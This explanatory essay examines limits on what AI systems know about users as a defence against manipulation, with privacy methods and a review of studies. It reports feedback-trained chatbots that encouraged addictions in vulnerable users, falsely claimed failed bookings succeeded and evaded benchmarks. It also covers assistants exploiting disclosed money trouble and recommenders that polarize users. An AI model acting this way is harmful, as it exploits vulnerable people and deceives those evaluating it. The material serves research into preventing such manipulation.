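# Limiting What an AI System Knows About Each User as a Defence Against Manipulation

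## What it means to limit what a system knows about a user

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, products or advertisements a person sees, and AI assistants answer people in conversation. Companies tune both to get measurable responses, such as clicks, sales or good ratings. They also hold a great deal of data about their users and use it for personalization, which means changing what a system shows or tells a person based on data about that person. Personalization makes these services more useful, but it can also be used to get clicks and sales by exploiting the weaknesses of particular people.

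One proposed defence against manipulation is an information cap, which is any limit on how much a system's output to a person may depend on data about that person. A company might show everyone the same thing, or sort users into groups and show everyone in a group the same thing. It might also add random noise to personal data.

Suppose a shopping assistant holds years of a customer's purchase records, which show that she buys on impulse when she is tired, mostly after eleven on weekday nights, and returns much of what she buys. An assistant tuned for sales could learn to save its offers for those hours. With a cap on what it knows about her, it would have only a coarse description, perhaps "buys kitchenware, lives in a city", and would make her the same offers at the same times as thousands of other people. It would probably also lose useful details, such as her shoe size.

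*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a forum post, proposes limiting the data that anyone can tie to a person's identity, arguing that a manipulator needs a good simulation of its target and that more data makes the simulation better. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each user wants, but concedes that a model that understands someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to tailor its manipulation.

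### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses their judgment, often covertly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes it from persuasion, which in the paper's narrow sense means openly offering someone reasons or incentives to weigh, and from coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. In this account, a coerced person still understands the situation and makes the decision, however unwillingly, while a manipulated person does not because the influence is hidden. The tired customer knows that the shop wants to sell her things, but not that it sent the offer at midnight because her records show that she gives in at that hour.

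On this account, manipulative practices are hidden, exploit vulnerabilities and target particular people, but only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Targeting makes manipulation more effective and so more worrying. A cap mainly limits targeting, so it cannot remove manipulation altogether, and its effect would differ between two cases that Susser and colleagues discuss. In the first, Uber's app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. The figure was arbitrary, and the prompt played on a preoccupation with goals that most people share. The app needed only the driver's takings for the shift, so a cap on history, character and mood would not prevent the prompt. The second case is a Facebook strategy document leaked in 2017. According to the Australian newspaper that obtained it, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young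 as fourteen at moments when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that the features were meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target ads. A scheme of the kind the newspaper described would depend on data about an individual teenager at a particular moment, so a cap would hinder it.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Anne Barnhill counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulation, but Susser and colleagues do not. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots. It lists exploiting vulnerabilities and personal targeting as separate features, and does not require every feature to be present.

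Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, a condition that is harder to apply to an algorithm than to a marketing department. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, instead describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training. For example, a recommender tuned for engagement may come to steer viewers into long video series, because people who have already watched hours of a series tend to continue. This can happen even if nobody at the company planned it. They use "intent" to mean that a system behaves as if it were planning how its conduct serves an objective, without making any claim about minds. They found no consensus definition of manipulation by AI systems and no reliable tools for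 measuring it.

For that reason, most experiments in this area measure persuasion. A researcher can record whether a participant changed her opinion or clicked, but it is much harder to record whether she understood what had influenced her. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, and its section on manipulation also covers other kinds of persuasion. An experiment in which personal data add little to the force of an argument therefore doesn't settle whether such data help a system manipulate people. A good argument for a vaccine is probably much the same for most people, but their weak moments vary a good deal more, so personal data could matter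 more to a system that exploits those moments.

### Where a cap can sit

Data about the customer pass through several stages before they affect her screen, and a cap can apply at any of them.

- Collection. The shop never records the hour of a purchase, or the assistant runs on the customer's own device and sends nothing back. The author of *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* leans this way, favouring end-to-end encryption and locally run models, because data are very hard to delete once they have left a person's machine.
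- Storage. The shop records the hour but erases it after a month, or keeps only totals.
- Input to the model. The shop keeps full records for refunds and accounting and bars most of them from the recommender. *A Policy Proposal*, another forum post, would let users choose which of their data a recommender may use.
- Output. Whatever data the system holds, it must show the same thing to everyone in a cohort, meaning a group of users whom the system treats alike.

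Limiting what a system records about a user protects against leaks as well as manipulation, since nobody can steal a record that does not exist. But the system can still infer missing information from other data. If a customer types "long day, can't sleep", the assistant can infer that she is tired without her purchase history. A cap on output prevents any such guess from changing what she sees. She cannot check this cap from her own screen, because that requires comparing what many people see.

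### Groups of at least k people

The usual rule for a minimum group size comes from work on medical records. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their families with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and looked up the governor, William Weld. Six people on the list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one in his ZIP code, so she could identify his medical record. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) reported that ZIP code, gender and date of birth alone probably made 87 per cent of Americans unique.

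Her remedy starts from the quasi-identifiers, the columns that an outsider could match against another source. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears at least k times. The ZIP codes and ages in the table below come from Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, and the last column is invented.

| ZIP code | Age | Buys on impulse late at night |
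|---|---|---|
| 4217 | 34 | yes |
| 4217 | 34 | yes |
| 1742 | 77 | no |
| 1742 | 77 | yes |
| 4217 | 34 | yes |

With ZIP code and age as quasi-identifiers, the table is 2-anonymous because one combination occurs three times and the other twice. If a single 1742 were changed to 1743, the table would no longer be 2-anonymous. A data holder can fix such a table by generalization, for example by replacing the ages 34 and 39 with "30–39", or by suppressing rows that fit no group. A larger k hides each person among more people, but Desfontaines knew of no law that suggests a value and found it hard to say how much risk a given k removes.

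The last column shows what the rule fails to protect. Nobody can tell the three 34-year-olds in 4217 apart, but all of them buy on impulse at night, so anyone who knows a person's age and ZIP code still learns the sensitive fact. This is a known flaw in medical databases. A seller hardly needs to tell the three apart, since it can send the midnight offer to all of them.

### Differential privacy

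Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, protects people with random noise instead of crowds. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a randomized output, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

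Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. This factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the guarantee is very weak.

Suppose the shop wants to publish how many customers bought something after midnight. One customer can change that count by at most 1, so adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with scale 1/ε is enough to hide any one customer. At ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by about 10 on average, up or down, which makes little difference to a count of 40,000.

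Differential privacy makes a disclosure about as likely whether or not a given person contributes data, but it does not prevent disclosure, according to *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016). Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use the method. NIST, the US standards agency, says a lack of standards has made vendors' promises hard to compare, and it issued guidelines for evaluating them in March 2025.

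A shop can comply fully with differential privacy and still learn that tired people overspend, because that is a fact about the population and would still hold if any one record were removed. The inequality can instead be applied to the offers a single customer receives, with her own records as the data that vary. She would then get any given offer with nearly the same probability whatever her records contained, which is a very strict information cap. A stricter variant, local differential privacy, adds the noise before the company receives a person's data. A looser one, joint differential privacy, limits what others can learn about each person from the outputs they see, but lets that person's own output depend freely on their data.

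### Counting in bits

These limits can all be measured in bits. A fact that is true of a fraction p of people carries −log₂ p bits of information about the identity of anyone it describes, according to a primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Each bit halves the number of candidates. A star sign carries 3.58 bits and a birthday 8.51. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, since log₂ of 8 billion is 32.9.

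Suppose the only information a system receives about a user is a label for one of n cohorts. If cohort i holds a fraction pᵢ of all users, the label carries −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits on average. This reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when the cohorts are equal in size. A thousand cohorts give at most about 10 bits, and if they divide the world's population evenly, each label covers some 8 million people.

The limit holds only for the average label. A cohort of 8,000 people worldwide reveals about 20 bits about each member, however few other cohorts there are. Setting a minimum cohort size limits what any single label can reveal. If every cohort has at least k members out of N people, no label reveals more than log₂(N/k) bits. Combining labels can still reveal more, because bits from independent facts add up. In EFF's example, a birthday, a gender and one thinly populated ZIP code total 33.3 bits. Overlapping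 facts add less; a star sign, for example, adds nothing to a known birthday.

All of this measures how close a system comes to identifying someone, not how well it could manipulate them. Whether someone buys on impulse when tired is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit on average, and a ten-bit label has room for ten such answers. A cap could leave every user 23 bits short of identification and still let through the one fact a manipulative seller wants, if the cohorts happen to correlate with people's weaknesses. A commenter on *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* who had worked on ad targeting for several years thought the business runs roughly this way, because most people fall into behavioural groups and a strategy fitted to the group is enough to manipulate the individual. This is one practitioner's impression, offered without data, but it is the main reason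 to doubt that coarse groups protect people.

### Data flowing out and content flowing in

Most privacy tools were not designed to prevent manipulation. In *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective*, Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett (2023) distinguish two flows of information between people and platforms. The "outgoing vector" carries data from users to the platform, such as searches, likes, locations and purchases. The "incoming vector" carries content back to users, which the platform selects and orders to suit the profile it has built of them. Their reactions to that content then become new outgoing data.

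Their analysis treats privacy mainly as a concern about the outgoing flow. Sweeney's rule fits that description, since it governs what an outsider can learn from a released table. Manipulation reaches people through the incoming flow. The two concerns overlap somewhat, because Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues allow that two principles of European data protection law probably restrain personalization as well. One is to collect no more data than a purpose requires, and the other is not to reuse the data for a different purpose. Still, a company could encrypt its records, sell no data, publish only noisy statistics, and go on sending the midnight offers.

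Their second point is that a platform interprets one person by comparing her with many others. If a study finds that people who score low on agreeableness are more prone to compulsive buying, anyone who knows a stranger's agreeableness score can guess at that stranger's buying habits, even if the stranger took no part in the study. A small minority of volunteers is enough to establish such a pattern. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that no individual can keep a platform from learning about her by withholding her own data.

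This is a strong argument against caps that people adopt one at a time, through privacy settings or encrypted apps. If a customer hides her purchase history, the platform can still infer it from similar customers who did not hide theirs. The argument is weaker against a cap that restricts the platform's output for all users, because the platform must then send her the same content as the rest of her cohort, whatever it infers about her.

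Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues do not propose such a cap, but want a third party to have a "collective perspective", meaning a continuing view, across a large and representative population, of how the data a platform holds about people correlate with the content those people receive. A public archive of ads does not provide this because it omits the characteristics of the people who saw them. One or two complaints are not enough either. To show that a housing ad passed over Black users, an investigator needs to compare the rates at which it reached Black and white users in samples large enough to rule out chance, which could range from dozens of people to hundreds of thousands. The third party could be a public agency or a regulated private body, and it could work from noisy aggregates without seeing anyone's raw data.

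Observation alone does not prevent manipulation, so the proposal relies on regulators, courts or public pressure to act on what the third party finds. But a cap on what a system knows about users would need much the same oversight. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues consider a rule that would let platforms personalize content using what users have stated about themselves, but not traits the platforms have inferred. They note that someone outside the platform would have to be able to trace which data was used to personalize the content in order to detect a breach.

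## Chatbots trained on user feedback that singled out vulnerable users

An information cap is worth its drawbacks only if a system would otherwise use personal data against people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that a chatbot can learn to do this without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a language model to win approval from simulated users. It learned to encourage addictions and other harmful habits in the few users who would reward it for this, and gave the rest sensible advice. The model was small and no real people took part, but the researchers also checked how the model behaved without a profile of the user, which makes the experiment a rough test of a cap.

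### The training loop

Companies have usually tuned chatbots on the judgments of paid annotators. Feedback from users, such as a thumbs up, is free and never stops arriving, so companies have good reason to train on it directly. To see where that might lead, Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and put it through repeated rounds of the same procedure:

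1. The model answers users in invented situations, which another language model wrote in advance.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

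The study used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or overspending. In the second, users asked an assistant to book a flight or a table, and the booking tool always failed without the user seeing it. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

In the first runs, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, meaning that they could rate harmful behaviour highly. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users' addictions. When a booking failed, the booking assistant told users it had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip so that the failure would not come up. The adviser left out the dangers of what users were considering, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. The same pattern appeared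 in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### Two users in a hundred

Probably not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants to hear that their addiction is fine, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in that setting. The model that played an exploitable user was instructed to favour answers that affirmed, for example, a decision to overspend. The chatbot saw the user's message and a short memory file giving the user's name, age, job, history and character traits, but not these instructions. The traits implied that exploitable users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, and that the other users made their own decisions.

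Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harm in those users while behaving properly with the rest. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were smaller. The model earns the highest total reward by treating the two groups differently, because independent users give low ratings to bad advice and users who want permission give low ratings to good advice.

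In one comparison, changing only two lines about a user's character changed the model's advice. The researchers took a model trained on feedback from users of whom 10 per cent were exploitable and gave it two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told the dependent version to take the drug and suggested exercise or meditation to the version who was open to other ways of handling stress.

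### Why ordinary evaluations missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when the model should correct or disagree with them, and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy benchmark measures whether a user's stated guess sways the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the model's comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions are kinder when the user claims to like the work. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent exploitable users showed no difference from the original.

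The test questions contain no sign of a dependent user, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only on a particular cue, although nobody planted this one. When the researchers asked the model trained with 10 per cent exploitable users about recommending drugs in general terms, its answer was that doing so is never excusable. Its response to a user with no profile warned against methamphetamine, but it recommended the drug when the researchers added two lines describing a dependent person. An evaluator can catch this only by testing the model on the kinds of users in its training data, which usually only the company has.

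A milder failure of the same kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in the company's prepared evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The fault was general enough for people to notice within days, but it would probably have lasted much longer if it had affected only one user in fifty.

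### When the system cannot tell people apart

Williams and colleagues suspect that models can learn to exploit paid annotators too, but they say a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It therefore cannot target that person's quirks and can only learn tricks that work on average across all annotators. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because the model can learn about them from the conversation.

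An information cap tries to put users in the annotators' position. It works by pooling, which means making a system choose one policy for several kinds of people because it cannot tell them apart. Suppose a share p of users is exploitable. Compared with honest treatment, manipulation gains the system a from each exploitable user and loses it b from each of the others. A system that can recognise exploitable users will manipulate them whenever a is above zero. A system that cannot must manipulate everyone or no one, and manipulation pays only if

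p·a > (1 − p)·b, or equivalently a/b > (1 − p)/p.

Take 1,000 users with p = 0.02 and a = b = 1. Manipulating everyone gains 20 and loses 980, so the capped system manipulates no one, whereas an uncapped one would manipulate 20 users. If a = 60 instead, manipulating everyone gains 1,200 and still loses 980, so the capped system manipulates all 1,000 users, while an uncapped one would still manipulate only 20. The cap cuts the system's net gain from manipulation from 1,200 to 220, but it exposes another 980 people to manipulation.

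| Share of users who are exploitable | Manipulating everyone pays if a/b is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1 in 300 | 299 |

The last row has some basis in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. A vulnerable person may not reward bad advice, so this rate is only a rough guide to p.

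Whether a/b can reach 49 depends on what the system maximises. On a ten-point rating scale, a cannot exceed 9, so b would have to be below about 0.2. Most people would then barely mind the manipulation, as with flattery, and a cap does little against manipulation of that kind. If the system maximises money, a has no fixed maximum. A gambling app might earn thousands from one compulsive player with a promotion that mildly annoys everybody else.

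The formula also applies to each cohort separately. If a company sorts its users into large groups and 40 per cent of one group are exploitable, manipulating that whole group is worthwhile once a/b exceeds 1.5. A group's size therefore matters less than how well it mixes exploitable users with the rest. If everyone shares the weakness, p is 1 and pooling gives no protection. This was true of the booking assistant, because no user could see that the tool had failed and the assistant needed no personal data to lie about it.

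### Finding exploitable users without a profile

All of this assumes the cap keeps the system from recognising exploitable users. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues changed what the therapy chatbot could know about its users and retrained it. Half the users in these runs were exploitable, so the results show how well the model could tell exploitable users from the others, but not what it would do if only 2 per cent were exploitable.

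The researchers first removed the memory file but left the user's attitude fairly clear from the message. For instance, one user wrote of being ashamed of smoking with a baby on the way, while another asked whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible. The model learned to target the second kind of user, and did so faster than it had with the file. The researchers then made the two kinds hard to tell apart from their messages. The model struggled when it saw a single exchange but had no trouble when it saw two.

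In the strictest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and in 20 per cent of conversations with the others. The 75 per cent figure may be close to the maximum, because the judging model did not count encouragement to overspend or overeat as harmful unless it had information showing that the user was gullible. The researchers estimated that the highest measurable rate without that information was around 85 per cent.

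In the last version, the memory file returned but did not mention gullibility. Instead, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. One exploitable user, for example, had a lucky red armband for matches. The model picked up this cue faster than it had picked up gullibility itself. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first, which would delay it learning that harmful behaviour is rewarded. A cap that deletes only sensitive-looking fields from a profile would miss a cue like this, since any harmless detail that correlates with the weakness can reveal it.

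The identical-openings result is less damaging to caps than it looks. Suppose the rates of 75 and 20 per cent held in a population with 2 per cent exploitable users. Of 1,000 people, the model would harm 15 of the 20 who are exploitable and 196 of the 980 who are not. It would lose heavily if a = b, and a/b would have to exceed about 13, rather than 49, for it to gain overall. As Williams and colleagues point out, the rates would change, because a model that is unsure about a user does better to go by how common exploitable users are. At 2 per cent it would probably hold back until it had stronger evidence, which a longer conversation could well provide.

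People often reveal that they are vulnerable without being asked. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants with a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards one of two options, always the one the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time without the hidden instruction, but when instructed to steer the customer towards the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to choose the voucher.

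To measure this, Jiang and colleagues paired each such message with one that stated the opposite, for example that money was no issue. Twelve of the 15 models used disclosed distress or money trouble to push the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points over the paired message, and mentioning anxiety raised it by 6.7. The effects were about two to three times as large in the newest Gemini model. Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting, and one of them almost never pushed the goal. The models had no stored profile of the customer, only one sentence in the customer's own message, so a limit on memory would have prevented none of this exploitation. It was caused by an instruction from the business rather than by training on feedback. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote but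 not what customers then did.

### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues built the link between users' character and their feedback into their simulation. Their instructions specified what each kind of simulated user wanted, and the memory files contained reliable hints of it. Real people are less consistent, so a real profile would predict their reactions much less well. Someone who asks for permission to gamble on Monday may be grateful for a refusal on Tuesday. The researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They judged a trial with real people to be very costly and ethically doubtful, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might be learning to harm its users.

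Later work supports parts of the result. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, came closest to repeating it, again with simulated therapy clients and a similar Llama model. They varied the share of "biased" users, who held unhealthy views and rated answers accordingly. On a general test of deception, the KTO-trained model behaved deceptively in 27.9 per cent of cases with no biased users and 31.1 per cent with 10 per cent biased users. The rise was small and did not grow steadily with the share of biased users but, unlike in the earlier study, a general test detected a change. Hu and colleagues did not report whether the model treated biased users differently from the rest, so their study does not test the central claim about targeting.

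In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI chatbot on feedback from real users. They built a model that predicts whether an answer will receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the most strongly tuned version received 28 per cent more hearts. It also said "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. This confirms that training on real reactions produces tricks for getting reactions, at least crude ones. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, but one would expect to find such people using it for these purposes.

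The simulation also assumed that some people reward answers that are bad for them, and there is better evidence for this from real use. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when the assistant confirmed a persecution story or scripted a user's romantic messages word for word. Rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs up more often than the average rated conversation. Training a system on those ratings would reward it for producing more such conversations.

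### Safety training and filters

A company would not need to limit what a model knows about its users if other methods could stop the model from learning to exploit them. Williams and colleagues tried two such methods. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up to three quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful as it was without them. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so the added examples mainly made the harm harder to detect.

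The second was a filter, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The booking assistant stopped lying about completed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all. The filter mostly failed to remove these conversations, although it was given the failed tool call and explicit instructions that hiding an error counts as deception. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with real data, where their predictor of hearts gave justified refusals lower scores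 and filtering its training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

Filters built for this purpose may do better. Jiang and colleagues trained small detectors to separate replies that exploit a customer's disclosure from ordinary sales talk. The detectors were right 79 per cent of the time when given only the reply and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models given only a question about the reply were right at most 62 per cent of the time. The detectors missed more cases when the customer really had disclosed a vulnerability, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences use much the same words. They also did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists newer remedies for deception more broadly, including training rewards aimed specifically at deception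 and signals from a model's self-monitoring.

A company can also keep users' reactions out of the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Meta used trained annotators' judgments as the main reward because users' reactions were too noisy, even after heavy filtering. In the end, it used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs up only to select training examples. This removes much of the direct incentive to please a particular user, but the training still aims to hold people's attention because the annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. Some annotators also ranked answers while chatting with the characters, which is the only arrangement in which Williams and colleagues expect a model to learn about its judges.

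## Models of recommenders and online shops that learn to steer people

The therapy chatbot learned to exploit weaknesses that its users already had. A system rewarded over many encounters with the same person can also gain by changing that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so a recommender loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the recommender gains 100 points for each later one. Over two videos the points cancel out, and over three or more the recommender gains by converting him.

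Recommenders are increasingly trained with reinforcement learning, which makes it possible for them to learn to steer people. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions, and companies such as YouTube and Meta have used it to raise long-term engagement. Research on this problem is almost entirely simulation and theory, because testing it properly would mean letting a system change real people's tastes.

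### Rewarding only the next click

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can learn to change its users even if it is rewarded only for the next click, a precaution meant to remove any later benefit from changing them. They call an incentive hidden when a strategy would raise a system's score but the system behaves as if the strategy did not exist. A change in the training method can lead the system to start using the strategy, even if the reward stays the same.

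In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but added a full point to the next round, much like giving up some reward today to make a user easier to please tomorrow. The learner counted only the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, cooperation often became the dominant behaviour. Each learner still counted only the current round, but the selection process favoured those that had cooperated earlier.

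They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a topic raised readers' interest in it, and readers came back more often if the top article suited them, so some drift in interests and audience was certain. Population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps, and faster with population-based training. The extra drift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that better recommenders are more prone to it.

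Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners. Each one works in its own copy of the environment for one step and then moves to the next copy. If a learner changes its users to get more reward later, it has moved on by then and another learner receives that reward. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

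On the simulated news site, rotation did not noticeably reduce the drift caused by population-based training. Without population-based training, rotation mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting because the copies start with identical readers but become different over time, so the best article for one audience is wrong for the next. Real groups of users differ from the start, so the same difficulty would probably arise immediately.

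Rotation, like an information cap, leaves the system's goal unchanged but removes something that steering depends on. A cap hides who the user is, while rotation removes the benefit of having influenced them. A rotated recommender could still know everything about a customer and exploit her in a single visit. If a recommender keeps the same audience for a year, it can still benefit from changing that audience as a whole, even with a cap.

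### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, who was strongly left-wing, initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Each time partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. The researchers based this much simplified rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people.

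The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and settled on a three-stage routine. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the routine on the centrist user, whose tastes would not change whatever it showed. It used the same routine on four kinds of user that were not included in training.

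The steering gained very few extra clicks. A simple rule that picked ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best collected about as many. Even so, training produced the steering routine every time the researchers repeated it.

The recommender's only data on a user were how many articles from each source it had shown in the current session and how many of them the user had clicked. It had no profile of anyone, so deleting a user's history between visits would have changed nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that removing the counts as well would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning, because the system could no longer connect its recommendations with their effects.

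The starting click rates give a rough estimate of the effect of such a strict cap. Averaged over the five users, each source gets 22 clicks per 100 articles, so a recommender that cannot tell users apart would at first gain no clicks by favouring one source. It could still show every user articles in a fixed order, with right-wing articles first and left-wing ones afterwards. If the first stage pushed both left-wing users to the ceiling, left-wing articles would then get 38 clicks per 100.

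| Clicks per 100 articles | Users as they started | After polarization to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender can tell users apart | 36 | 68 |
| Recommender cannot tell users apart | 22 | 38 |

On these figures, the cap halves the gain from steering, from 32 clicks to 16, and lowers the quality of honest recommendations from 36 to 22. It would not protect the right-wing users either, because the left-wing articles in the second stage would polarize them as a by-product. Pooling worked better in the chatbot case because bad advice lost the chatbot ratings from most users, whereas the first stage of this script loses nothing. The result assumes that opposing articles polarize people and that the training process can find the script, but it shows that a system can gain from steering people it cannot tell apart.

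### Penalizing changes in taste

The main alternative to a cap is to change the system's goal without limiting its information. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model predicts how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender, so a company could check the recommender for unwanted effects before releasing it.

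They then define some changes in taste as safe. One reference point is the tastes a user had at the start. Another is the tastes the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which the researchers call natural shifts. The recommender trains on a sum of three terms:

r(current tastes) + ν₁ · r(initial tastes) + ν₂ · r(tastes after random recommendations)

Here r is the engagement that the chosen item would produce in someone with those tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the two safeguards. If a viewer came for cooking videos but now mostly watches gambling streams, recommending another gambling stream scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

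Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who became more predictable when their tastes moved towards certain points, which rewarded steering. The totals below weight all three terms equally.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over time, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
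| Rewarded over time, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users to tastes their former selves would not have shared. The penalty removed most of this shift and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The recommender rewarded only for the next choice pushed users the same way, though less strongly, so a short horizon does not fully solve the problem. In a more realistic version, the researchers trained the recommender on their predictive model instead of on the simulated users. The penalty still worked, and engagement fell by only 14 per cent.

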